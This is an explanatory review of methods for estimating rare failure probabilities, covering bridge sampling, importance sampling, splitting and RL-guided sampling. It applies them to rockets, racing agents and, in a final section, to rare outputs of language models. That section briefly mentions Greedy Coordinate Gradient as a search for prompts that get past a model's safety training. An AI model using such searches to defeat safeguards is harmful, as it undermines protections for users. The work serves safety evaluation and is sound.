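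Unlike plain downhill steps, these moves don't need a Hessian to correct for squeezed samples, because the gradient changes only the momentum. Balls at the same position all get the same push, so the combined space of positions and momenta shears like a deck of cards, with no change in volume. The rotation in step 3 also preserves volume. The acceptance rule corrects for the finite step size, and for an inaccurate gradient as long as step 5 uses the true safety score. A bad gradient causes more rejected moves, but the chain still targets the right distribution.

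**Estimating each ratio.** Bridge sampling compares two neighbouring stages using samples from both. Suppose that β increases by δ. The ratio of the new Z to the old one is

(average of e^(−δm/2) over the old samples)/(average of e^(δm/2) over the new samples)

For the first increase in the table, from 0 to 0.62, the two averages are about 0.301 and 3.01, so the ratio is 0.1. The tester could estimate the same ratio by averaging e^(−δm) over the old samples alone, but a few samples with small margins could dominate that average. With both sets, each average has to correct for a smaller difference between the distributions.

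The estimate is more accurate when neighbouring stages overlap more. Adding stages would increase the overlap, but each added stage needs more simulator runs. Sinha and colleagues instead train a normalising flow at each stage to map the samples to something close to a standard normal distribution. This change of coordinates leaves Z unchanged, but two distributions that barely overlap in the original space can both be close to standard normal in the new one, which makes the ratio between them much easier to estimate.

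The flow also helps the samples move through narrow, curved regions, where Hamiltonian moves work poorly. Training it uses existing samples, so it needs no extra simulator runs. Calculating the warped ratios takes two more runs per sample at each stage, which adds little if each sample already makes many moves.

### The error bound and what it assumes

The error depends on the overlap G between neighbouring stages, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient. To calculate it, multiply the two normalised densities at each point, take the square root, and add up the results over the whole space. G is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Sinha and colleagues prove that

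relative mean-square error ≤ 2KD/N

where K is the number of stages after the nominal one, N is the number of samples per stage, and D is an upper limit on 1/G². The proof assumes that N is very large and that the samples make enough moves to forget where they started. It also requires the share of failures in the final stage to be at least one third.

In the example, 1/G² is largest between β = 2.50 and β = 5.52, at about 2.55, so the bound is 25.5/N. Sinha and colleagues also give a more exact formula, which comes to about 7.5/N here, so a relative error of 10% takes about 750 samples per stage without warping. Ideal splitting with 10% survival would need about 3,800 samples per level.

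Without warping, making T moves per sample at each stage requires N(1 + KT) simulator runs in total. Ten moves would take about 38,000 runs in the example, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo. But the cross-entropy method needed only about 3,450 on the same problem, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated if one bell curve fits the failure region well.

The advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures get rarer. K is roughly proportional to |log p|, and the error bound and the amount of computation both grow with K, so their product grows with log(p)². For plain Monte Carlo, the same product is about 1/p. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim an efficiency gain of order 1/(p log(p)²), which, with natural logarithms, is about 5,200 for one failure in a million and 2.3 million for one in a billion.

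These figures leave out constant factors. If Z falls by a factor of ten at each stage, D is 2.5 and each sample makes ten moves, the bound implies a gain of about 550 for a failure probability of one in a million. The claim also requires D and T to stay roughly the same as p shrinks. If the rarest failures lie in a narrow region where samples move slowly, T may have to grow, which would reduce the gain.

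### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on six problems, giving each method the same number of simulator runs. The table shows the relative mean-square error over ten repetitions. For the racing agents it includes only the variance, because the reference values were too uncertain to measure bias.

| Problem | Failures per million | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Bridge sampling without warping | Neural bridge sampling |
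|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-corner example | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | 16 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket 1 | 23 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 240 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Attention agent (racing) | about 25 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| World-model agent (racing) | about 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on every problem, but gradients don't explain all of its advantage. Without warping, bridge sampling did worse than splitting on the two-corner example and Rocket 2, even though splitting doesn't use gradients of the score. Warping made the largest difference on MountainCar and the racing problems.

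MountainCar's failure region is extremely irregular, which makes it hard for a Markov chain to move around in it. Splitting had an error of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for plain Monte Carlo and 0.09 for neural bridge sampling. But the 0.24 came from only ten repetitions and was probably lucky. With at most 100,000 runs and 16 failures per million, the formula for plain Monte Carlo gives an expected error of at least 0.62, so it isn't clear from these results that splitting is worse. Neural bridge sampling's error was much lower than both the measured and expected errors for plain Monte Carlo, though 0.09 still corresponds to a relative error of about 30%.

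The rocket experiment shows how engineers might use such estimates. More powerful thrusters make landing safer but reduce the payload. Sinha and colleagues asked whether either of two designs would miss a landing pad with a 15-metre radius fewer than ten times in a million landings. Neither design met that standard. Both plain Monte Carlo and neural bridge sampling showed this for Rocket 2, but only neural bridge sampling could confidently rule out Rocket 1. The engineers would then know that they needed a larger pad or a better rocket.

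The sampled failures also show how the rockets fail. Most failures came from gusts at high and medium altitudes. Rocket 2 failed about ten times as often as Rocket 1, but its failures were more alike.

The two racing agents had almost the same average reward, 903 (standard deviation 49) for the attention agent and 899 (standard deviation 46) for the world-model agent. Sinha and colleagues defined failure as a reward of 150 or less on a randomly generated track, and the attention agent failed about 2.6 times as often. The reference runs had about 50 expected failures for the attention agent and 19 for the world-model agent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Plain Monte Carlo, with a much smaller budget than the reference runs, didn't distinguish the agents at rewards below 160, while the neural bridge sampling estimates clearly favoured the world-model agent.

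The racing simulator doesn't supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model of the score, and used its gradients instead. They also found that failures at a looser threshold of 225 tended to occur where the track's shape changed sharply between checkpoints. The attention agent had two failure modes and the world-model agent had one.

### Starting a Markov chain at a known failure

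Reinforcement learning can find failures even when the simulator provides no gradients. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) trained a policy to steer a simulation towards its most probable failures, as in adaptive stress testing. They built a proposal distribution around this policy and corrected the estimate with importance weights. But these weights can vary enormously when a run contains many random disturbances, and their next method did not use them.

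Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, use reinforcement learning to find a highly probable failure and start a Markov chain there. The chain then moves within the failure region by the same kind of random walk that multilevel splitting uses. Because it starts among the most probable failures, it avoids many of the early steps usually needed before the samples become useful.

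The chain produces examples of failures but not p, because a set consisting entirely of failures contains no information about how common successes are. To estimate p, Lipkis and Agogino use path sampling, which can be seen as bridge sampling with infinitely many stages. Their barrier has the same form as the one in neural bridge sampling, with the margin replaced by d(x), the closest the run came to failure. As the barrier strength b increases, ln Z falls at a rate equal to the average distance d among the samples at that strength. Adding up these changes gives

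ln p = −∫₀^∞ (average of d at strength b) db

In the example where failure means x exceeds 4, the average distance starts at about 4 and falls towards zero. The area under the curve is 10.36, and e^(−10.36) is about 3.2 in 100,000, which is the correct failure probability.

One test of this method used a drone whose altitude changes at random over five steps, where failure means dropping more than 15 metres. The exact failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹², so ln p is −25.34. After 100,000 learning episodes, 10 million trials gave an estimate of −25.48 for ln p, or 8.6 × 10⁻¹² for p, which is 13% too low. The standard error in ln p was 0.575, equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in p, so such close agreement was partly luck. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 300 billion runs for a comparable relative error.

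Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of ln p were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average. Lipkis and Agogino observed this bias but didn't explain it. The way they choose the barrier strengths probably contributes. They draw θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set b proportional to 1/|ln θ|, so each term in the average contains a factor of 1/(θ ln²θ). Values of θ near zero are rare but produce terms so large that the variance is infinite. Most runs miss some of these large terms, which makes the area too small and ln p too high. The infinite variance also makes the usual confidence interval unreliable.

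Their other test involved a programming error. A hovering drone should correct its position whenever it drifts from the centre of a square, but a wrong sign in the code stops it from correcting along the diagonals, so random noise can carry it out of the square. Reinforcement learning found this weakness in about 10,000 trials, and a chain of 10 million trials produced many examples, while the same number of plain Monte Carlo runs produced none.

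This test didn't estimate p. The sampled failures still showed some of the learned policy's asymmetry, although more sampling gradually reduced it. A chain started at one known failure can take a long time to reach other failure modes, so early samples may be misleading about which modes are most common.

### Letting a surrogate do the search

When a simulator is computationally demanding, a tester can search a surrogate and save the real runs for the estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) takes this approach. It uses a surrogate to guide the choice of proposal and corrects for that choice with importance weights.

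Counting failures on the surrogate alone would be much riskier. Suppose a surrogate misclassifies one test case in 10,000, while the real system fails once in a million. The surrogate's mistakes could outnumber the real failures by 100 to one. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) gives the possible bias at very small probabilities as a reason to combine surrogates with sampling. If the tester runs the real system on every draw that enters the estimate, the surrogate's errors affect only how many draws are needed.

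The same distinction applies to dominating points. Bai and colleagues suggest training a neural network to recognise the failures of a complicated system, then estimating how often the network's output crosses the threshold. This estimates the failure probability of the network's approximation. To estimate the real system's, the tester can keep the same proposal but run the real system on the draws. However, the exhaustive search no longer guarantees that the proposal covers every failure mode, because the network may have missed one.

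Gradients can also shape the proposal for a language model, whose outputs are sequences of discrete words. Yang and colleagues use a differentiable surrogate for a chosen event to change the model's weights so that the event becomes more common. Their training objective also limits changes that would make the estimate unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

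## When can an importance-sampling estimate be trusted?

An importance-sampling estimate is right on average for any proposal that meets the support condition. But the average can be right even when almost all the possible estimates are too low, because a very few are far too high. A tester who gets only one estimate will then almost certainly underestimate the failure probability.

### Missing one corner

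Suppose a search in the two-corner example finds (3, 3) and stops. The tester doesn't know about the other corner and uses a bell curve centred at (3, 3) as the proposal, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A bell curve has positive density everywhere, so the support condition holds. The weight at (x1, x2) is exp(9 − 3x1 − 3x2).

A quarter of the draws land in the right-hand corner, so 10,000 draws produce about 2,500 failures. By the formula from the worked example, each variable contributes a factor of e⁹ · Φ(−6) ≈ 7.99 × 10⁻⁶ to the mean square of the scores, and the product of the two factors is 6.39 × 10⁻¹¹. The right-hand corner has probability 1.82 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing the mean square by the square of this probability gives 19.2. Subtracting 1, dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 4.3%. The tester therefore reports 1.8 failures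 in a million, give or take 4%, when the true rate is 3.6 in a million.

A draw lands in the left-hand corner only if it falls at least six standard deviations to the left of the proposal's centre. The probability of landing there is Φ(−6)/2, or about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance that any of 10,000 draws does so is about 5 in a million. Draws there have an average weight of about 3,700, so a single one would raise the estimate to about 0.37, which is 100,000 times the true failure probability. Multiplying 0.37 by 5 in a million gives 1.8 in a million, the missing half of p, so the estimate is unbiased only because of this tiny chance of a huge overestimate.

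The left-hand corner adds (e⁹/2) · e⁹ · Φ(−6) ≈ 0.032 to the mean square of a score. For plain Monte Carlo the mean square is just p, so the true variance with importance sampling is about 8,900 times that of plain Monte Carlo. A relative error of 10% would take about 240 billion draws, compared with 27 million for plain Monte Carlo.

In 1997, Paul Glasserman and Yashan Wang published counterexamples to the usual advice, which had been to move the proposal to the most likely failure. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, cite their work as the classic demonstration that this can fail when there are several dominating points.

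Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, use a one-dimensional example to prove that an importance-sampling estimate can miss a failure region undetected. Failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the tester samples from a normal distribution centred at γ. The estimate's true relative error grows exponentially with γ. But unless the tester takes exponentially many draws, the estimate almost always settles near the probability of the right-hand tail alone, and the error calculated from those draws doesn't reveal the problem.

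### Why the usual checks don't catch it

A common check is the effective sample size. For the failures in a batch, it is the square of the sum of their weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights. It equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. The table compares the one-corner proposal with the equal mixture of two bell curves from the previous section, using 10,000 draws from each.

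| | Bell curves at both corners | Bell curve at the right-hand corner only |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that fail | 25% | 25% |
| Effective sample size of the failures | 520 | 520 |
| Apparent relative error | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Typical estimate | 3.6 in a million | 1.8 in a million |
| True relative error | 4.3% | 49,000% |

A tester can use the draws to calculate everything in the table except the true error. But the failure rate, effective sample size and apparent error are the same for both proposals, and a tester who doesn't know p can't tell that 1.8 in a million is too low. More draws don't help until there are around two billion. Until then, the apparent error keeps shrinking and the estimate gets closer to the wrong number.

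The effective sample size is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, D, which measures how far a proposal's failures are from their nominal proportions. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes this connection as well known. With enough draws, the effective sample size is the number of failures divided by 1 + D. An effective sample size of 520 out of 2,500 failures implies that D is about 3.8, but the true value for the one-corner proposal is about 610 million.

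Yang and colleagues show the same effect in a toy experiment with a discrete set of outcomes and a proposal that concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches contain no samples from the other side, so the estimates of D fall far below the true value. The failures that the proposal draws least often contribute most to D, so the estimate is least reliable when coverage is worst.

Yang and colleagues also measured the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(q_F(x)/q*(x)) over the proposal's own failures. Estimates of it clustered near the true value, which makes it useful for training a proposal. But it is easy to measure partly because the failures a proposal misses affect it so little. A proposal that reproduced the right-hand corner perfectly and never reached the left-hand one would have a divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69. Yang and colleagues don't claim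 that keeping the reverse divergence low guarantees coverage.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, criticise the sample variance on more general grounds. They prove that for any tolerance a tester chooses, the estimated variance will probably fall below it within a number of draws that depends only on the tolerance. Some problems need far more draws than others, so a test that will probably be passed within the same number of draws on every problem can't be valid. The number in the theorem is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so this is an objection in principle, but they also give a practical example. The proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The true mean of the weights is 1, so the actual error is known. In a run of up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation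 stayed fairly small and gave a misleading picture of that error.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and accepting the estimate if this average is below, say, 1%. This check worked much better for the coins. But in the one-corner example, no failure in the right-hand corner can have a weight above e⁻⁹, or 0.00012, and the weights of 10,000 draws add up to about 0.018. The largest share is at most about 0.7%, so the estimate passes. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own check, in which one of many outcomes has half of the target's probability and the proposal rarely draws it.

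### Two standards of efficiency

Researchers can't tell from the draws that a proposal is good, so they try to prove it mathematically. They usually consider a series of problems in which failure becomes rarer and ask how fast the number of draws has to grow. Let Z be the weighted score of one draw.

- **Bounded relative error** means that the variance of Z divided by p² stays below some fixed limit as p approaches zero. A fixed number of draws then gives the same relative accuracy however rare the failure is.
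- **Logarithmic efficiency**, also called asymptotic efficiency, means that ln(mean of Z²)/ln p approaches 2. The number of draws may grow without limit, but more slowly than any power of 1/p.

For plain Monte Carlo, the mean of Z² is p, so the ratio of logarithms is 1. The ratio can't exceed 2, because the mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean. For the one-corner proposal, the ratio approaches 0 as the corners move outwards, which is worse than with plain Monte Carlo.

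The problem of a normal variable exceeding a threshold shows the difference between logarithmic efficiency and bounded relative error. With the proposal centred at the threshold, a relative error of 10% takes about 450 draws for a threshold of 4 and 930 for a threshold of 8. The number of draws only doubles, while the failure probability falls by a factor of about 50 billion. The number of draws keeps growing roughly in proportion to the threshold, so this proposal is logarithmically efficient but doesn't have bounded relative error. Owen's exponential proposal, which starts at the threshold, meets both standards. Bai and colleagues note that bounded relative error is sometimes too strict to achieve, and many proofs aim only for logarithmic efficiency.

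Both standards describe a limit, so neither gives the number of draws a particular test needs. The proofs also depend on knowing the shape of the failure region, which a tester with a black-box simulator doesn't know.

### How many draws does a proposal need?

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a more direct answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises:

K = average of ln(q*(x)/q(x)) over draws from q*

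By their theorem, a good estimate needs roughly e^K draws. The average relative error is small with many times more draws than that, but with many times fewer the estimate probably falls well short of p. Both results depend on ln(q*(x)/q(x)) not varying much from one failure to another.

In plain Monte Carlo, q*(x)/q(x) is 1/p for every failure, so K = ln(1/p) and e^K = 1/p, the average number of runs per failure. When failure means exceeding 4, this is about 31,600. For the proposal centred at 4, e^K is about 4, and for the one centred at 8 it is about 5,200. Estimates start to be meaningful at about e^K draws. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes many more, about 450 draws for the proposal centred at 4 and 1.1 million for the one centred at 8.

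For the one-corner proposal, e^K is about 117,000, which is far too low. The logarithm is about 1.8 for a typical failure in the right-hand corner and 21.5 for one in the left-hand corner, so the average of 11.7 is far from both. The theorem still holds because its exact bounds include a term for this variation, which is large here.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that covers both kinds of case. It uses the ratio of a failure's importance weight to p, where failures are drawn in their nominal proportions, as q* would draw them. The estimate becomes accurate if and only if this ratio is almost always small compared with the number of draws, N. In the one-corner example, the ratio is about 6 for half of the failures and 2.2 billion for the other half, so N must be well above 2.2 billion. The paper also shows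 that seeing plenty of failures is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate.

Both results explain why an estimate fails, but they are hard to use as checks. Calculating K requires knowing q*, and a tester who knew q* would already know p. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this, and they doubt that estimating K from the draws would help, because that estimate would have the same problem as the sample variance.

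### When the variance is too pessimistic

An estimate can be accurate even when its variance is huge. Suppose failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above 3 or below −6, and the proposal is a bell curve centred at 3. The left-hand tail contains less than a millionth of the failure probability p, so missing it does no harm. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is typically within about 2% of the true value. But a draw below −6, though very unlikely, would have an enormous weight, and this possibility makes the variance about 8,000 times that of plain Monte Carlo. By variance alone, this proposal is about as bad as the one-corner proposal.

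Bai and colleagues argue that the standard criteria are too strict because they rely on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound how often an estimate can be far from the truth. The inequality holds for every distribution, so it can be very loose for a particular one. Bai and colleagues propose a criterion called probabilistic efficiency, which directly requires the estimate to be close to p with high probability, using a number of draws that grows only moderately as failures become rarer. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a proposal can meet this criterion by covering only the most significant dominating point. This matters most when there are many variables, because finding every dominating point can then take an impractical amount of computation.

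Even an infinite variance can be harmless in practice. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average absolute error may still be moderate. Beh and colleagues study the bell curve closest to q* when both its centre and its spread can vary. If failure means exceeding 4, this curve is centred at 4.23 with a standard deviation of 0.22. It falls off so quickly that the estimate has infinite variance. Yet e^K is only about 1.5, and it stays near that value however high the threshold is. In 10,000 draws the proposal will rarely produce a value above 5.1, but such values contribute only about 0.5% of p. The infinite variance may still matter to a tester who wants very high precision. Beh and colleagues conjecture that once there are enough draws for plain Monte Carlo to work too, its error may shrink faster than that of importance sampling with this curve.

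A tester can't tell from the draws whether the other failures start at −6, where they don't matter, or at −3, where they make up half of p. Bai and colleagues recommend their criterion as a complement to the older ones for problems where finding all the dominating points is infeasible, and they warn of the risk of underestimation. Their result doesn't justify the one-corner proposal, because the two corners are equally significant and a tester would have to include both.

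### Many variables and long sequences

The number of draws required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In the coin example, e^K is about 3,700 for reproducing 100 flips of the biased coin with a fair one, about 14 million for 200 flips, and about 5 × 10³⁵ for 1,000 flips. A few draws then have almost all the total weight, which is known as weight collapse or degeneracy.

Small errors in placing the proposal have a similar effect. In *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018) consider a bell curve that should be centred at the nearest point of a convex failure region but misses it by a distance d. They prove that this error multiplies their upper limit on the mean square of the scores by e^(d²). The factor is 1.09 if the centre is off by 0.3 in one variable, but about 8,100 if it is off by 0.3 in each of 100 variables, because the total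 distance is then 3.

For a language model, the weight of an answer is the product of one ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). If these ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean square of the weight is 1.01 raised to the number of tokens. That is 1.6 for 50 tokens, which is easy to handle, but about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues warn that even modest differences at individual steps can add up in this way.

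High dimension alone doesn't cause the weights to collapse. If a proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor, all failures have equal weight, however many variables there are. Collapse comes from changes that have nothing to do with failure, like those to the extra inputs in the earlier tilting example, so a good proposal leaves the distributions of most variables unchanged.

Multilevel splitting has no importance weights to collapse, but it can still miss failure modes. Suppose that one mode contains one in a thousand of the survivors at an early level but most of the failures at the end. With 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none starts in that mode. If none does, and the later random moves are too small to reach it, the final estimate is far too low. The acceptance rate and the fraction surviving each level may still look normal, because the samples move freely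 within the modes they occupy. Arief and colleagues note that splitting relies on the samples mixing well enough, and that this appears difficult to prove for a black-box system.

Yang and colleagues saw an extreme form of this problem when they tried another group's Markov chain method, which makes local changes to a language model's output. The method found no examples of events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000.

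### Mixing in the nominal distribution

The simplest protection against huge weights is a defensive mixture. For each draw, the tester uses the nominal distribution with probability α, such as 10%, and the chosen proposal otherwise. The weight becomes

w(x) = p0(x)/(α · p0(x) + (1 − α) · q(x))

If a mixture proposal takes a share α of its draws from the nominal distribution p0, the denominator of each weight is at least α · p0(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. The support condition also holds. The mean square of the scores is at most p/α, compared with p for plain Monte Carlo, so N draws from the mixture are at least about as accurate as αN plain runs. If the original proposal was already good, taking 10% of the draws from p0 reduces its efficiency by only about a tenth.

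The nominal draws also provide an upper limit on p when no failures are observed. Each draw from the mixture fails with probability at least αp, so by the rule of three, if N draws produce no failures, p is below about 3/(αN) with 95% confidence. For α = 0.1 and N = 10,000, this limit is 0.3%. The same rule limits the probability of any part of the failure region that the tester specifies beforehand, such as failures with negative x1, if no draws fall in that part.

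In the one-corner example, mixing in 10% of nominal draws reduces the number needed for a 10% relative error from 240 billion to about 137 million, which is still five times what plain Monte Carlo needs. A tester with only 10,000 draws would hardly benefit, because about 1,000 of them would come from the nominal distribution, with a 0.2% chance that any landed in the left-hand corner. Almost every such tester would still report 1.8 in a million with a small apparent error. The upper limit of 0.3% on the probability of a failure on the left would be valid, but it is about 800 times p. Reducing that limit to the left-hand corner's true probability would take more than 16 million draws.

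### Looking for what the proposal missed

Testers can also start several searches or adaptive runs from different random points. In the two-corner example, a descent from a random starting point is equally likely to reach either corner, so ten descents have only a 0.2% chance of all ending in the same one. But the fraction of starting points that lead to a failure mode has no fixed relation to that mode's probability. If only 1% of starting points lead to a mode, the tester needs about 300 searches for a 95% chance of finding it, even if that mode accounts for most of p.

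Another check, which needs no new draws from the proposal, is to compare the estimate with plain Monte Carlo at a milder threshold, where failures are common enough to count. In the two-corner example, let the milder threshold be −1.5, so that a test case counts if |x1| and x2 are both at least 1.5. This happens in 0.89% of nominal runs, so 10,000 plain runs would give about 89 such cases, with a relative error of about 11%. The original 10,000 draws from the one-corner proposal, counted at the same threshold, would typically give 0.45% with an apparent error of 6%. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, much more than chance would explain, so the tester would know that something was missing. Plotting the plain cases would show that half of them were on the left.

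This works because both corners appear at the milder threshold in the same proportions as at the real one. If a failure mode appears only when the threshold is close to −3, the final estimate can be far too low even if the comparison looks perfect.

### Settling for an upper bound

Arief and colleagues deal with possible gaps by estimating an upper bound on p. Their method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means the inputs are arranged so that increasing any of them can turn a safe case into a failure but never the reverse. For example, if a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes at a certain rate, it must also crash when that vehicle brakes harder and everything else stays the same.

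The method has three steps:

1. Collect test cases with any rare-event method, run the system on them, and record which ones are safe. By monotonicity, any case with no input larger than in a known safe case is also safe.
2. Train a neural network to separate safe cases from failures, then adjust its cutoff until it classifies as safe only cases that step 1 has shown to be safe. Everything else counts as a failure.
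3. Find all the dominating points of this enlarged failure region by exhaustive search, and estimate the region's probability with a mixture of bell curves centred on them.

The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least p. If the first step misses a failure mode, the tester has no safe cases that rule it out, so the mode stays in the enlarged region. Missing a mode therefore loosens the bound, whereas in ordinary importance sampling it would make the estimate too low. Arief and colleagues call their guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate. It means that, with high probability, the estimate is at most a chosen percentage below p, and that the number of draws grows only as a power of ln(1/p).

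The guarantee depends on monotonicity, which fails in the two-corner example as originally stated. With x2 at 3, the system fails when x1 is −3 but is safe when x1 is 0. Replacing x1 with |x1| would satisfy the assumption, but the tester would have to know about the symmetry first.

The bound can also be very loose. Suppose a system with two standard normal inputs fails when their sum is at least 6, which has a probability of about 0.0011%. If the tester knows only that (2.9, 2.9) is safe, every case with either input above 2.9 counts as a possible failure. The bound is then 0.37%, about 340 times the true probability. More safe cases near the boundary would tighten it, but the number needed rises quickly as inputs are added.

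Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, report that the upper bound on the failure probability p becomes more conservative extremely quickly as the number of variables grows. They propose choosing the proposal distribution from the network's best guess at the failure region, then running the real system on samples drawn from that distribution. They report reaching a relative error of 10% with 43 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo, and an efficiency gain of more than 600-fold for a traffic-sign classifier. The resulting estimate can be much closer to p than the upper bound is. This matters when engineers compare two vehicles with similar failure rates, because the vehicle with the lower upper bound isn't necessarily safer. However, the estimate no longer has a guarantee against underestimating p.

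## How are failures from rare inputs to language models estimated?

A language model's failures can be rare because very few prompts trigger them, or because the model picks its words partly at random and only occasionally gives a bad answer to an ordinary prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) isolated the first cause by making the model deterministic.

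A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in this experiment it always outputs the token with the highest logit. The tester chooses a target token and a nominal distribution of prompts, and wants to know how often a prompt drawn from that distribution makes the model output the target, which counts as a failure. The safety score is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's logit, so it is below zero when the model fails.

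The eight prompt distributions draw the token at each position independently, so most prompts are gibberish. One generates hexadecimal characters, another Spanish words, and a third "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. The target tokens are harmless, but they stand in for harmful behaviour because a program can recognise them without error.

Wu and Hilton ran three small models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution. They counted how often each token was the output and used these counts as reference values. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then use roughly 65,536 prompts per target. In that many random prompts, a model outputs even a target with a probability of 10⁻⁵ only 0.66 times on average.

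### Two importance samplers

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) applies exponential tilting to each position in the prompt separately. It makes a token more common if that token tends to raise the target's logit:

qᵢ(x) is proportional to pᵢ(x) · e^(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here pᵢ(x) is the nominal probability of token x at position i, and sᵢ(x) is the token's average effect on the target's logit, which the method approximates with gradients. The temperature T controls the strength of the tilt. With T = 1, if one token raises the logit by 2 more than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by about 7.4.

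The method averages the effects over prompts drawn from the proposal, but the proposal depends on those effects, so the method works in rounds. It starts with the nominal distribution as the proposal. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 prompts, measures the gradients and updates the proposal. The final estimate averages the importance-sampling estimates from all the rounds.

ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. If the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same, no single token helps much on average, so ITGIS has little basis for raising any token's probability.

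Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts whole prompts instead, with a proposal proportional to p0(x) · e^(L(x)/T), where L(x) is the target's logit for prompt x. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so the method uses a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, runs the model on the new prompt, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training.

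The walk gives the weights only up to a constant, so MHIS uses self-normalised importance sampling, which divides by the total weight of all the sampled prompts. The prompts with the largest weights are ordinary ones with a low target logit. If the walk rarely visits them, the total weight is too small and the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated the constant made little difference, because most of the error came from other steps.

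### Two ways to extrapolate

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on random prompts, fit a distribution to its activations, and calculate how often the target would occur under that distribution. They can produce an estimate even if none of the prompts produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler method. For each prompt, it records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It then assumes these gaps follow a normal distribution and calculates the probability that the target has the highest logit. (The experiments used a slightly more flexible formula with fitted constants.) If the target is on average five standard deviations short, the normal distribution gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The data can't confirm the shape of the distribution that far out, because a sample of 65,536 draws from a normal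 distribution typically reaches about 4.2 standard deviations, while a one-in-a-billion event lies at 6.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) stretches the same sample further by recombining parts of it:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the activations (the model's internal numbers) just before the final step that turns them into logits.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that they have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between directions. This is called whitening.
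3. Find the shortest whitened activation that would produce the target. This is the design point of the first-order reliability method, now inside a neural network.
4. Split every activation into the part that points towards the design point and the rest.
5. Combine each first part with each remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and calculate the share that would produce the target.

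Sorting the first parts makes step 5 fast, because for each remainder the values that produce the target form a single interval.

The method assumes the two parts are independent. Suppose the target requires both to be unusually large, and each is large enough in one prompt in 10,000. The sample then contains six or seven examples of each, and recombining them gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁸. But if a tenth of the prompts that make one part large also make the other large, the true probability is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. Whitening removes the overall correlation between the parts, but a link that involves so few prompts would barely affect that correlation.

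Even when the two parts are independent, recombining them helps only if both matter. Wu and Hilton calculate that if two normally distributed parts contribute equally, the method needs about 1/√p samples to estimate a probability p, or 10,000 when p is 10⁻⁸. If only one part matters, it needs 1/p samples, or 100 million, the same as plain Monte Carlo.

### The 2024 ranking

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If R is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

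R − ln R − 1

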